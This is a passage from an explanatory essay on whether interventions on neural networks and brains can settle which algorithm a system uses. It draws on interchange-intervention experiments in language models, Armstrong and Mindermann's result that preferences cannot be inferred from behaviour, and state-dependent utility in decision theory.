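These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, when its weights are random and its activations are perfectly precise. They also ran a small trained network on 1,280,000 inputs and found no two that produced the same state.

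The proof builds a translation one layer at a time.

1. Give each of the algorithm's variables its own new coordinate, and choose the coordinates so that any one of them is enough to identify the state of the whole layer. This is possible because only countably many states arise, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. Since the state also identifies the input, we can look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have.
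2. An interchange intervention copies some coordinates from another run, which can produce a combination that never occurs normally. For each such combination, work out what the algorithm would output.
3. Make the translation send that combination to an unused state of the layer from which the rest of the network will produce that output. We cannot run out of these states, because a small enough change to a state leaves the output the same.

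A layer that enters a different state for every input is an input memory, like the record in Chalmers's zero-printing device. Such records grew too fast when each component needed its own region, but here each coordinate can depend on every unit in the layer, and a perfectly precise number can store a record of any length. Real computers and brains have limited precision, so the theorem does not show how much they could store this way.

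### Finding algorithms in random networks

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such translations in practice. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a translation so that interchange interventions have the effects that an algorithm predicts. They then measured how often the predictions were right for interventions not used in training.

The first experiment used the matching task and a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear translations, in this case rotations, accuracy for the matching circuit fell sharply in the third layer. This would normally suggest that the network had finished comparing the pairs by then. With flexible non-linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

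The results for language models were more striking. Suppose a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody. It should predict "Juana" as the next word. One algorithm for this task has a variable for whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of small language models, and reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights. The theorem does not cover these models because they can't do the task. The largest model they tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but their most flexible translations were almost perfectly accurate at every stage.

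Another of their experiments comes closest to a controlled test, because they knew in advance which method each network used. They trained one network to compute "P and Q, or Q and R" by working out "P and Q" and "Q and R" and then combining the results. They trained another to compute the same formula by working out "P or R" and combining it with Q. With linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect for the method each network was trained to use, and only about 75% and 65% for the other method. With non-linear translations, both methods scored almost perfectly in both networks.

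For most of the algorithms Geiger and colleagues tested, finding the translations that the theorem guarantees was not hard enough to rule out the wrong algorithms. The difficulty they stress arose with one odd algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first picture and then does everything else in a single step. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50% with every translation they tried. They could fit a translation to 1,000 training examples but not to 1,280,000, probably because the network they used as a translation was too small.

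### Linear translations

An obvious response is to allow only linear translations, whose new variables are weighted sums of the old ones. This restriction has some independent support. Each unit in a network first takes a weighted sum of earlier activations, so later layers can easily read information stored in this form. Neuroscientists often make a similar assumption when they use linear regression to match brain recordings to a computational model. Researchers have also found linear encodings of many variables in language models, including the sentiment of a text and whether a statement is true.

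But some networks store information in other ways. Small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can store every occurrence of a symbol along a single line and mark each one's position in the sequence by its magnitude. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that encoded a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, but that may be partly because most researchers had looked only for linear encodings. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since a strict limit may cause researchers to miss algorithms that a network uses, and they see no principled way to decide how far to relax it.

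Linear translations can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. We can simplify their example to two numbers:

1. Let g be the new unit's activation, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let s be a quantity that controls the verb, so that the model predicts "is" when s is negative and "are" when it is positive. After "The man next to the counter", both g and s are −1.
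2. Translate these into u = g and v = s − g. The translation is linear, and we can reverse it because s = u + v. At the moment, u is −1 and v is 0.
3. Now give u the value it would have for a woman, 1, and leave v alone. Since s = u + v, s becomes 1, and the model predicts "are".

The model appears to use the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, although the unit that records gender isn't connected to anything. The same thing happened with the two circuits. Intervening on one variable means holding the others fixed, so what the intervention does depends on what we count as the other variables.

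Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a link of this kind between gender and verb number in a real Pythia model, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also prove that rotations can produce such links under stricter conditions. In another experiment, they studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, a task for which other researchers had suggested it has a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying that variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a translation that reliably produced such changes. But when they deleted the two dimensions the translation relied on, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

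This is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for damage. It also suggests that we can test whether a system uses an algorithm by checking both that we can control the system through a variable and that the system performs worse when that variable is removed. The second check would show that the gender variable is fake, but we would still need candidate variables to apply it to.

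### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues consider allowing only translations that are natural, or that fit an independent theory of what the system's states represent. But neither limit follows from their view of causal explanation, on which explaining something means knowing how to control it and what would have happened in other circumstances. Any translation that satisfies their definition gives us this kind of control, and lets us change one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the rest alone. They are therefore inclined to accept the definition without either limit, and to conclude that a true claim about implementation may explain very little.

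They think a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose the child who compared shapes and faces can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the matching circuit, she should be able to compare pairs of arrows without learning a new method, because the arrows can take the place of the faces. If the circuit appears only under a complicated translation fitted to shapes and faces, we have no reason to expect this. Other researchers have found that locating variables with linear translations helps predict how a language model will perform on variations of a task, such as a change of currency in a question about prices.

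One of the 2025 experiments supports this view. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained translations on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with new names, they could no longer find the algorithm in a Pythia model with random weights. In the trained model, non-linear translations still worked perfectly and linear ones worked fairly well. Testing on new names distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, which the original test had not.

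However, the test has to be demanding enough. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the non-linear translations also worked on inputs they had not been trained on, but their success didn't show which method a network used. Those inputs were new examples of the same kind, and perhaps more different inputs would have distinguished the two methods. How different the inputs should be depends on what we want to predict, and Geiger and colleagues accept that the right limits may differ between brains and machines and from one task to another.

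### The woman's brain

If only groups of neurons can count as variables, the complete wiring diagram of the woman's brain will rule out most algorithms. But this limit would also rule out algorithms she really uses if their variables share neurons. If we instead allow every translation, and her brain meets the theorem's conditions, the diagram rules out only algorithms that would make her behave differently. A real brain probably doesn't meet those conditions exactly, because it discards much of the information from its senses. Even so, we can't use interventions to determine which algorithm she uses until we have decided what may count as a variable.

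We might also find an algorithm that fits without knowing which patterns of activity correspond to its variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions even if we don't know where the more detailed model represents each of the other's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there can be more than one way to align the same two models. If one of the variables were the woman's belief that her train leaves at nine, we might know that she has it without knowing which brain activity it is.

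The appeal to prediction works well for neuroscientists with limited data. If they have watched the woman plan journeys only in her own city, they have good reason to prefer an algorithm that also predicts what she will do in a city she has never visited. But Geiger and colleagues concede that it would be hard to ask for more than their definition if we wanted to explain only one precisely specified pattern of behaviour, in one system at one time. Someone with the complete diagram is close to that position. They can already calculate what she would do in any city, so they would need some other reason to say that she uses one algorithm rather than another.

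## Rival readings of one causal structure

Suppose the neuroscientists find such a reason and settle on one algorithm. They know which pattern of activity in the woman's brain corresponds to each variable, and every line of the algorithm's table holds as a strong conditional. They still have to decide which variables are her beliefs, which are her desires and which part of the algorithm is her planner. Stuart Armstrong, who with Sören Mindermann proved the theorem about planners, has written a series of essays on how much freedom there is in that choice.

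### Behaviour, algorithm and tags

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. With *black-box* knowledge, we know the agent's policy and can predict what it will do in any circumstances. With *white-box* knowledge, we know its algorithm, including how each module works and how the modules connect. With *structured white-box* knowledge, we also know what the modules mean, because each has a correct tag, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector". A commenter on the essay compares a white box to a program whose variable names have all been replaced with random strings. We can still run the program line by line, and the tags would restore the names.

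If we can run an agent in any environment, we can in principle work out its whole policy. Getting from one level to the next is harder. Many algorithms produce the same policy, if only because we can always add steps that do nothing, and engineers usually choose the model that suits their purpose. Preferring simple algorithms also works well for choosing an algorithm, although Armstrong thinks simplicity does not help in the same way with tags. People rarely go through the levels in order to understand each other. They use their instinctive theory of mind to assign tags directly from what others do. They can tell that someone who freezes on stage is probably afraid without knowing her algorithm.

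Armstrong's example is a diagram in which observations affect a belief module and a preference module, and both of these affect an action selector. He erases the tags and reassigns them. Swapping "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged. If tags are only labels, he can also call a module "Tuna". He can redraw the boundaries between modules, so that each tag covers a different part of the agent. Or he can shrink the belief and preference modules until they only pass information along, and count everything else as part of the action selector.

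We can exclude "Tuna" and the more arbitrary boundaries by requiring the arrows to run between the tags as they did in the original diagram. This still allows the swap, because the diagram has the same shape when the two modules change places. It also allows the action selector that absorbs everything, because the arrows don't limit a module's size. Armstrong therefore thinks we need structural assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. With enough of these, our concept of preference might be so rich that only something that was clearly a preference could fit it. But we would have to supply the assumptions ourselves, because we can learn only the algorithm from observation.

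### A device with two registers

An imaginary device makes these alternatives easier to check. It stands between two places, one with food, and has two registers in separate parts of its body. Register m holds "left" or "right", and register v holds +1 or −1. When the device starts, it goes to side m if v is +1 and to the other side if v is −1. An experimenter can set either register without disturbing the other, so the device meets Chalmers's rule about separate regions. It is surely too simple to have a mind, but it illustrates how two components could share the causal roles of belief and desire.

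We can read the device in at least four ways:

1. *Plain.* Register m is a belief about which side the food is on. A v of +1 is a liking for food, and −1 is a dislike of it. The planner is rational, so the device goes to the food if it likes food and away from it otherwise.
2. *Self-defeating.* Register m is the same belief, but +1 is now the dislike and −1 the liking. The planner always picks the worse side, given what the device believes and wants.
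3. *Reversed.* Again, +1 is the dislike and −1 the liking, but "left" in m is now a belief that the food is on the right, and "right" a belief that it is on the left. The planner is rational.
4. *Crossed controls.* Register m is the side where the device wants to be. A v of +1 is a belief that its controls work normally, and −1 is a belief that they are crossed, so that steering left would take it right. The planner is rational.

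| m and v | Device goes | Plain | Self-defeating | Reversed | Crossed controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, +1 | left | food on left, likes it | food on left, dislikes it | food on right, dislikes it | wants left, thinks controls normal |
| left, −1 | right | food on left, dislikes it | food on left, likes it | food on right, likes it | wants left, thinks controls crossed |
| right, +1 | right | food on right, likes it | food on right, dislikes it | food on left, dislikes it | wants right, thinks controls normal |
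| right, −1 | left | food on right, dislikes it | food on right, likes it | food on left, likes it | wants right, thinks controls crossed |

Every reading gives the correct movement in every row. In the second row of the last column, the device wants to be on the left but thinks its controls are crossed, so it steers right. Because the controls are in fact normal, it goes right.

Arithmetic explains why all four readings work. Let −1 stand for left and +1 for right, so that the device's movement is the product m × v. Changing the sign of both registers leaves the product the same, since (−m) × (−v) = m × v. Changing the sign of v alone reverses the product, but the self-defeating planner reverses it again. The registers can also exchange roles, because m × v = v × m.

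The readings also agree about what would happen under any intervention. Suppose an experimenter changes v from +1 to −1 while m holds "left", so that the device goes right instead of left. On the plain reading, it has come to dislike the food that it expects on the left. On the self-defeating reading, it has come to like that food and therefore avoids it. On the reversed reading, it has come to like food and thinks there is some on the right. On the crossed-controls reading, it still wants to go left but has acquired a false belief about how to get there. A reading only renames the registers' values and describes the planner in those terms. As long as different values get different names, every true strong conditional about the registers translates into a true one about beliefs and desires.

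If we actually crossed the device's controls, it would steer right but go left when m is at "left" and v is at −1. All four readings predict this too, and they differ only on whether the device got what it wanted.

Shagrir's gate P also allowed more than one interpretation, but only because we could group its voltages in two ways, each giving a different automaton. Here, all four readings share the same grouping and automaton. They also don't depend on a complicated translation, since anyone can inspect the registers directly.

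Now suppose a sensor that smells food sets the register m to the side the food is on. Many philosophers would then reject the reversed reading, because m carries information about where the food is. Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality* describes a theory of this kind by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. One part of it combines the classic use principle for desire with a matching one for belief, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Of the four readings, only the self-defeating one fails this test.

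The other part of Stalnaker's theory concerns what causes a belief. He holds that, under optimal conditions, we believe something only if it is so. This excludes the reversed reading, on which the device believes the food is on the left exactly when it is on the right. That seems a good reason to reject the reading, but it relies on a principle about which causal relations give a state its content. Someone who kept the reversed reading could accept every fact about the sensor and conclude that the device is always mistaken about where the food is. The sensor is weaker evidence against the crossed-controls reading, on which the smell of food on the left makes the device want to go left, much as the smell of bread makes people want to go into a bakery.

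Armstrong's *Poker example* presents a human case with the same structure, devised by Xavier O'Rourke. Alice holds four tens in the last round of a poker game and can lose only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has raised, and Alice must call or fold. She may think he is very unlikely to have the pair, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he does. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose because she wants to take Bob home and expects him to be more receptive if he wins. She calls if she expects calling to bring the result she wants, whether a win or a loss, and folds otherwise.

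Alice's choice therefore constrains the combination of her belief and her desire, but neither separately. Asking her may not help, since people often have reasons to hide their poker strategy and their romantic interests. Giving Alice more options, such as raising again, might distinguish the four cases. But Armstrong points out that in a more realistic story, she could also have more theories about Bob and more motives, so her wishes might not become any easier to discover.

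### The theorem about behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the same point in general. For any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their proof uses a planner that ignores R and always returns π, which they call *indifferent* and write as p_π. This planner works even with the reward function 0, which gives every action the same score, so we can account for everything a person ever does without attributing any preferences to her.

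At the other extreme is the *greedy* planner, p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward:

p_g(R)(s) = the action a for which R(s, a) is highest

To get a policy π from this planner, let R_π(s, a) be 1 if a is the action that π takes in situation s, and 0 otherwise. Then p_g(R_π) = π. The reward function now contains the whole policy and the planner does almost nothing, so an agent of this kind wants, at every moment, to do whatever it does.

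They also define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Given any goal, −p does what p would do for the opposite goal. If (p, R) is a decomposition of π, then so is (−p, −R), because two reversals cancel out:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

So for every account of what a person wants, there is another that gives her the opposite desires and a planner that works against them. For the greedy planner, this is the *anti-greedy* pair (−p_g, −R_π), which describes an agent that always takes the action it hates most. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler pairs would not exclude any of these pairs.

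Planners that someone might seriously propose also cause problems. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a woman bids for chocolate in an auction where her best strategy is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to her. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour".

| | Milk | Dark |
|---|---|---|
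| **Announcer mentions 60** | €50 | €40 |
| **Announcer mentions 0** | €30 | €20 |

Perhaps she values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and has an anchoring bias, so irrelevant numbers pull her bids towards them. Or perhaps she has no such bias, but gets €10 worth of pleasure from naming prices close to numbers she has just heard. She might even value dark at €40 and milk at €30, and make the same bids because the word "sweet" adds €10 to them and "sour" takes €10 off. Armstrong lists six such combinations. Choosing among them takes about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) of information that her bids do not contain.

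Such mistakes can lead anyone who tries to help her to serve her badly. The *regret* of a policy is how far its expected reward falls short of the best policy's. If we know nothing about someone's planner, then whatever we do for her, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes our regret at least half the greatest possible regret. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted their paper to a conference, one reviewer objected that this part contained little new, because an unknown planner plays the same role as unknown corruption.

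### From behaviour to mechanism

The theorem assumes that we know only a policy, so it does not directly apply to a brain whose mechanism we know. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong suggests that it still holds if we replace planners with algorithms that turn reward functions into policies. This is true in that, for any reward function and any policy, some algorithm turns the first into the second. But if we already know the algorithm, we cannot choose one to suit us, and we need to work out what the theorem then implies.

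Suppose we agree that the device's desire is in register v and that m is part of the situation in which it acts. The two values of v produce two policies. Let π₊ be the policy of going to side m, and π₋ the policy of going to the other side. We now have to assign a reward function R₊ to +1 and another, R₋, to −1, and find a single planner that meets both conditions:

p(R₊) = π₊ and p(R₋) = π₋

The indifferent planner fails because it returns the same policy for every reward function. If a device's desires make no difference to its planner's output, a component that changes what the device does cannot be its desire. No planner will work if R₊ and R₋ are the same, since a function cannot return two policies for one input.

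But if R₊ and R₋ differ at all, a suitable planner exists. We can stipulate that p returns π₊ for R₊, π₋ for R₋, and anything at all for other reward functions. So +1 could be a love of music and −1 a love of silence, with a planner that responds to a love of music by going to side m. The same argument works for a component with a hundred values that produce a hundred different policies, since we can assign any hundred different reward functions to those values. Causal knowledge therefore rules out the claim that desires make no difference, but it does not determine what the desires are for.

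The music example needs a planner that makes sense only as a list of stipulations. The greedy planner is much more natural, and it also fits the causal structure. We can read +1 as a desire to go to the side m indicates, and −1 as a desire to go to the other side.

We can restore the indifferent planner by counting both registers and the circuit that connects them as the planner, and setting the reward function to 0. Changing v then alters the planner instead of the desire, so the resulting change in the device's movement is no longer an objection. This resembles Armstrong's diagram in which the action selector includes everything else. It does not violate Chalmers's rule about regions, because m and v still have separate places and the rule does not determine how many regions belong to the planner.

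Sign reversal can keep the same boundaries. On the self-defeating reading, v is still the desire, the planner is still everything connecting the registers to the motor, and the device responds to every change in v just as it does on the plain reading. If the plain reading is the pair (p, R), the self-defeating reading is (−p, −R).

The reversed reading has the same planner-reward pair. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the planner's failings, and a device that cares only about food will make the same movements whether it chooses well from a false belief or badly from a true one. Their notation therefore doesn't distinguish two quite different accounts of the device. If we know the mechanism and agree that m is a belief, we can at least state the difference, because only the reversed reading gives "left" the content that the food is on the right.

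### Inside the planner

Perhaps the planner's own workings would show whether it serves the device's desires or defeats them. Armstrong tests this idea in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* by writing out an algorithm for Alice's poker decision. It calculates a weighted average of two numbers:

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

Alice calls if P is greater than 0.5 and folds otherwise. The number h₁ depends on her cards and the cards on the table, and h₂ depends on how Bob has behaved. We would naturally take P as her estimate of the chance that she will win, and conclude that she wants to win. If the algorithm made her call when P was *less* than 0.5, we would say she wanted to lose.

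This lets us tell apart two versions of Alice who fold for different reasons. One considers only Bob's behaviour, expects to lose and does not want to lose, while the other considers only her own cards, expects to win and does not want to win. Their algorithms have different values of a and opposite inequality signs.

However, the conclusion depends on what h₂ means, and the algorithm specifies only how this number varies with Bob's behaviour. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer who looks confident when his cards are bad. With the same code, the version of her that considers only Bob's behaviour would still fold when he looked confident, but she would now be folding in order to lose.

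Armstrong thinks a more elaborate algorithm would narrow the possibilities. If h₂ also took Alice's cards as an input, and rose when they improved, we would have more reason to interpret it as an estimate of her chances. He makes a similar point about Codenames, a game in which one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses which word it refers to. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin". Alice's algorithm uses its map of how Bob associates words and picks "New York", which is on the coast. We might say that she is trying to win with a bad map, or that the map records which words Bob does *not* associate and she is trying to lose. But if the map belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, the first interpretation seems much better.

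This supports the functionalist's hope that a brain has fewer readings than a toy. The registers m and v have only one role each, so we can relabel them without relabeling anything else. A state with a hundred roles is harder to relabel, because the new label has to fit all of them. But Armstrong claims only that a rich algorithm narrows the sensible interpretations to a few, not to one. And if we relabel all the connected states together, as on the reversed reading, the new labels still fit one another.

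He also accepts that a known mechanism can favour one reading only if we add something to it. In *Anchoring vs taste*, he compares two influences on how much someone will pay for a bar of chocolate. In one scenario, she watches a film in which someone spins a wheel that stops at either £0.01 or £100. She bids £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In the other, she sees someone bite into the bar and learns whether it contains nuts. She bids £1 if it doesn't and £3 if it does. We want to call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a preference.

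Armstrong supposes that she has two modules. A modeller picks out the important facts and passes them to an assessor, which outputs a price. The assessor also receives everything she sees, so it can respond to facts that the modeller has not passed on. In a human-like agent, the modeller passes on whether the bar has nuts but nothing about the wheel, which influences the assessor anyway. If we add the rule that facts the modeller leaves out are irrelevant to what the agent wants, then the wheel's effect is a bias and the effect of the nuts probably reflects a preference.

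Armstrong then describes a second agent that makes the same bids, but whose modeller passes on the number and leaves out the nuts. Under the same rule, this agent's response to the number is a preference and its response to the nuts is a bias. The rule therefore lets us tell the two agents' preferences apart by a difference in mechanism that does not appear in their behaviour. But the rule is not part of either mechanism, and someone could reject it without being wrong about how the modules work. Armstrong also assumes from the start that "modeller" and "assessor" describe the modules accurately.

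Armstrong raises this last difficulty in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*. In its example, a person values an object by combining three subroutines, which calculate her need for it, her feelings about it and the value of similar things. A random number that influences the calculation of need looks like an error, because it has nothing to do with what she needs, but one that influences her feelings might be part of what she enjoys. The conclusion about feelings would change if we swapped the labels of the "feelings" and "similar things" subroutines. Armstrong proposes to determine the right labels by finding out what each subroutine does in other situations, for example whether it always retrieves memories of similar objects.

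Looking inside an agent in this way means treating two systems differently even if they behave identically. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* presents this as a drawback of using people's internal models to learn their preferences, and *Three anchorings* adds that it conflicts with "some version of functionalism". It need not conflict with Lewis's version, which considers the relations between inner states. But for Lewis's definitions to settle which reading is right, common-sense psychology would have to contain clauses that only one reading satisfies, such as the clause that people usually do what they think will get them what they want.

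### Desires outside the mechanism

All these readings assume that some part of the system is a desire. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* questions this. Suppose an agent's algorithm has parameters a, b, c and d, and its preferences are f(a, b, c, d). The function f might not be part of the algorithm. Only people watching the agent would ever calculate it, and the agent's programmer would have no use for it. We could then understand the algorithm perfectly and still find no module to label "preferences".

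Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, analyses an example of this kind from Daniel Dennett. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful for prediction, since opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program never represented any such goal. Cummins suggests several ways the queen could still come out early. For instance, the program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the queen only if it finds no good move. If it rates moves by aggressiveness, few early moves will score well, and it will reach the queen too soon. Or its tactics might be so poor that good opponents regularly force the queen out, in which case the goal is the opponent's.

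Cummins distinguishes executing a rule from representing it, so he would not say that the program believes it should move its queen early, even if one of its instructions were to do so. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it does not believe that it should. A state counts as a belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces are comes close to meeting this standard, but its instructions do not.

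The same thing happens in the device if an engineer removes register v and wires the motor so that the device always goes to side m. If m is still a belief about where the food is, the device seems to like food, but none of its components is the liking. We could still say that the device dislikes food and m is a reversed belief, or that it likes food and m is the side where a smell of food has made it want to be.

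Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but he thinks the observers' function f is then just another model, in the observers' heads. A programmer's variable names might not be the most useful for every purpose. Another commenter argues that we talk about preferences because doing so makes agents easier to predict. In ice hockey, for example, the teams change ends after the first period. Someone who knows what each team is trying to do can describe the second period at once, but someone who has only learned each player's movements would have to start again. Armstrong replies that this division may be convenient for people because they already have a theory of mind, but may not be simple for an observer without one.

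The commenter's objection is right about many systems, and perhaps about parts of the brain, but it does not help us choose between readings. If we say a person's preferences are f(a, b, c, d), we have to explain why they are not -f(a, b, c, d), combined with a planner that reverses it. Two observers could know every parameter of the woman's brain and still describe her preferences with different functions.

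Armstrong accepts the consequence. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. People instinctively interpret each other in much the same way, which makes the interpretation seem like part of the world. A reader, Veedrac, objects that Armstrong has confused preferences with the numbers we use to describe them. We could describe temperature on a scale that gave colder things higher numbers, but some things would still be hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac says, he prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and anyone who denies it is wrong.

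The comparison is good because it shows that reversing a scale does not always produce a rival account of the facts. But we can tell which of two objects is hotter without choosing a scale, since heat flows from the hotter one to the colder. Veedrac thinks that a person's emotional state similarly distinguishes liking from disliking, and that liking something is an objective condition. A functionalist can accept this only by specifying the causal role that makes a state a like rather than a dislike. In the two-register device, v has exactly the same causes and effects whether we call it a like or a dislike. For the woman's likes and dislikes to differ, something in her brain must connect them to more than her choices.

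## Trading probability against utility

Many of the rival readings so far make the agent look foolish. The self-defeating device works against its own desires, and the reversed one is always wrong about where the food is. We could exclude such readings by requiring the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility and to update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. But the agent's choices would then depend only on the products of probabilities and utilities. We can therefore raise a probability, lower the utilities it multiplies by the same factor, and get a different reading on which the agent is equally rational.

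### A chance of rain

Suppose the woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella to the station. She gives rain a probability of 0.2 on the first reading of her brain and 0.5 on the second. The other numbers are the utilities of the four possible outcomes.

| | Rain (0.2) | Dry (0.8) | Expected utility | Rain (0.5) | Dry (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take umbrella** | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
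| **Leave it** | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

She takes the umbrella on both readings. On the first, she expects a dry day but would hate to get wet. On the second, she thinks rain is as likely as not but minds getting wet much less.

To get from one reading to the other, we choose a positive weight w(s) for each state of the world s. We multiply the state's probability by its weight, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and divide every utility in that state by the same weight:

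P′(s) = w(s)P(s) / Z, where Z = Σ w(s)P(s)

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) / w(s)

When we calculate the expected utility of an act a, the weights cancel:

Σ P′(s)U′(a, s) = (1/Z) Σ P(s)U(a, s)

Every act's new expected utility is therefore its old one divided by the same positive number, so the ranking of acts stays the same. In the example, rain has a weight of 4 and dry weather a weight of 1, so Z is 1.6, and dividing 4.8 and 4.0 by 1.6 gives 3.0 and 2.5. By choosing other weights, we can give rain any probability between 0 and 1. If rain's weight is 396 instead of 4, she is 99% sure that it will rain and hardly cares whether she gets wet.

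New evidence does not separate the readings. Suppose she sees dark clouds, which are three times as likely if it is going to rain as if it is not. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of rain by three. On the first reading, the odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7. On the second, they go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 3/4. The second odds are still four times the first, so the same weights convert one reading into the other.

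This happens with any evidence E, because Bayes's rule makes the new probability of s proportional to P(E|s)P(s). Multiplying P(s) by w(s) multiplies this product by w(s) too and leaves P(E|s) unchanged. Clouds therefore indicate rain equally strongly on both readings, and the same evidence would change her mind. She leaves the umbrella at home once the odds of rain fall below 1:8 on the first reading or 1:2 on the second, and evidence more than twice as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one takes her past both thresholds.

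### Registers for probability and utility

Suppose the neuroscientists find that her brain stores probabilities and utilities separately. One register for each state holds the logarithm of a number proportional to the state's probability, and four other registers hold the utilities of the outcomes. Evidence updates the probability registers by addition, since adding logarithms multiplies the numbers they represent. The planner converts the logarithms back, multiplies the results by the utilities, adds up the products for each act and chooses the act with the larger total.

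The rain register holds −1.61, the natural logarithm of 0.2, and the dry register holds −0.22, the logarithm of 0.8. On the second reading, the rain register has its zero in a different place, so we add 1.39, the logarithm of 4, to its value. That gives −0.22, the same as the dry register, so on this reading rain and dry weather are equally likely. The registers for the two rainy outcomes also use a different unit, so an 8 stands for a utility of 2.

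If an experimenter adds 1.10, the logarithm of 3, to the rain register, the odds of rain triple on both readings. Raising the number for a rainy outcome makes that outcome more attractive on both readings. As with the two-register device, every true strong conditional about the registers translates into a true one about beliefs and desires on either reading.

The second reading is arguably perverse, because it measures utility in one unit when it rains and in another when it doesn't. It would look worse still if the registers held ordinary probabilities that always added up to 1, since we would then have to read a number p in the rain register as a probability of 4p/(1 + 3p). This is some reason to prefer the first reading, and an engineer would certainly choose it. But nothing guarantees that a brain uses the same unit for every state, and when we prefer simple codes we add something to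 the causal facts. Another process that used the utility registers without multiplying by probabilities would be better evidence.

### State-dependent utility

Leonard Savage hoped to derive both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he considered preferences among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world. He proved that if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, an expected-utility formula represents them with a single set of probabilities and with utilities that are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But the proof gives this result only if each consequence has the same utility in every state, and *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) explains that choices cannot confirm this condition. If utility can depend on the state, any probabilities that rule out no state she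 considers possible will fit her preferences, even though those preferences still satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

Two of those axioms seem to exclude state-dependent utility. One, P3, requires that a person's preference between two consequences not depend on the state. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that someone strolling in a park may prefer to have an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun. This preference violates P3 if carrying an umbrella counts as a consequence. We could avoid the violation by describing the consequences as being wet or dry and having one's hands full or free.

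The other axiom, P4, requires that changing the prize not change which of two events a person would rather bet on. Karni and Schmeidler illustrate how this can fail with a man buying life insurance. A sum of x dollars has a utility of x if he is alive and √x if he is dead. Event F has a probability of 1/20 and can happen only if he is alive, while event G has a probability of 1/3 and can happen only if he is dead. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on F, because its expected utility is 100/20 and G's is only 10/3. For $25, he would rather bet on G, because 5/3 is more than 25/20.

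His preferences violate P4 because the ratio of the two utilities varies with the sum. If every sum were worth half as much to him dead as alive, he would satisfy both axioms and make the same choices as a man who valued money equally whether dead or alive but thought death less likely.

Baccelli adapts another example from a 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose that a dollar will be worth one euro if a certain event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. A woman is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. If a dollar has the same utility for her in both cases, she gives the event a probability of 1/2. If instead a euro has the same utility for her in both cases, the dollar she would win if the event doesn't happen is worth half as much to her as the dollar she would win if it does, so she gives the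 event a probability of 1/3. The probability we attribute to her therefore depends on which currency we assume has a constant utility.

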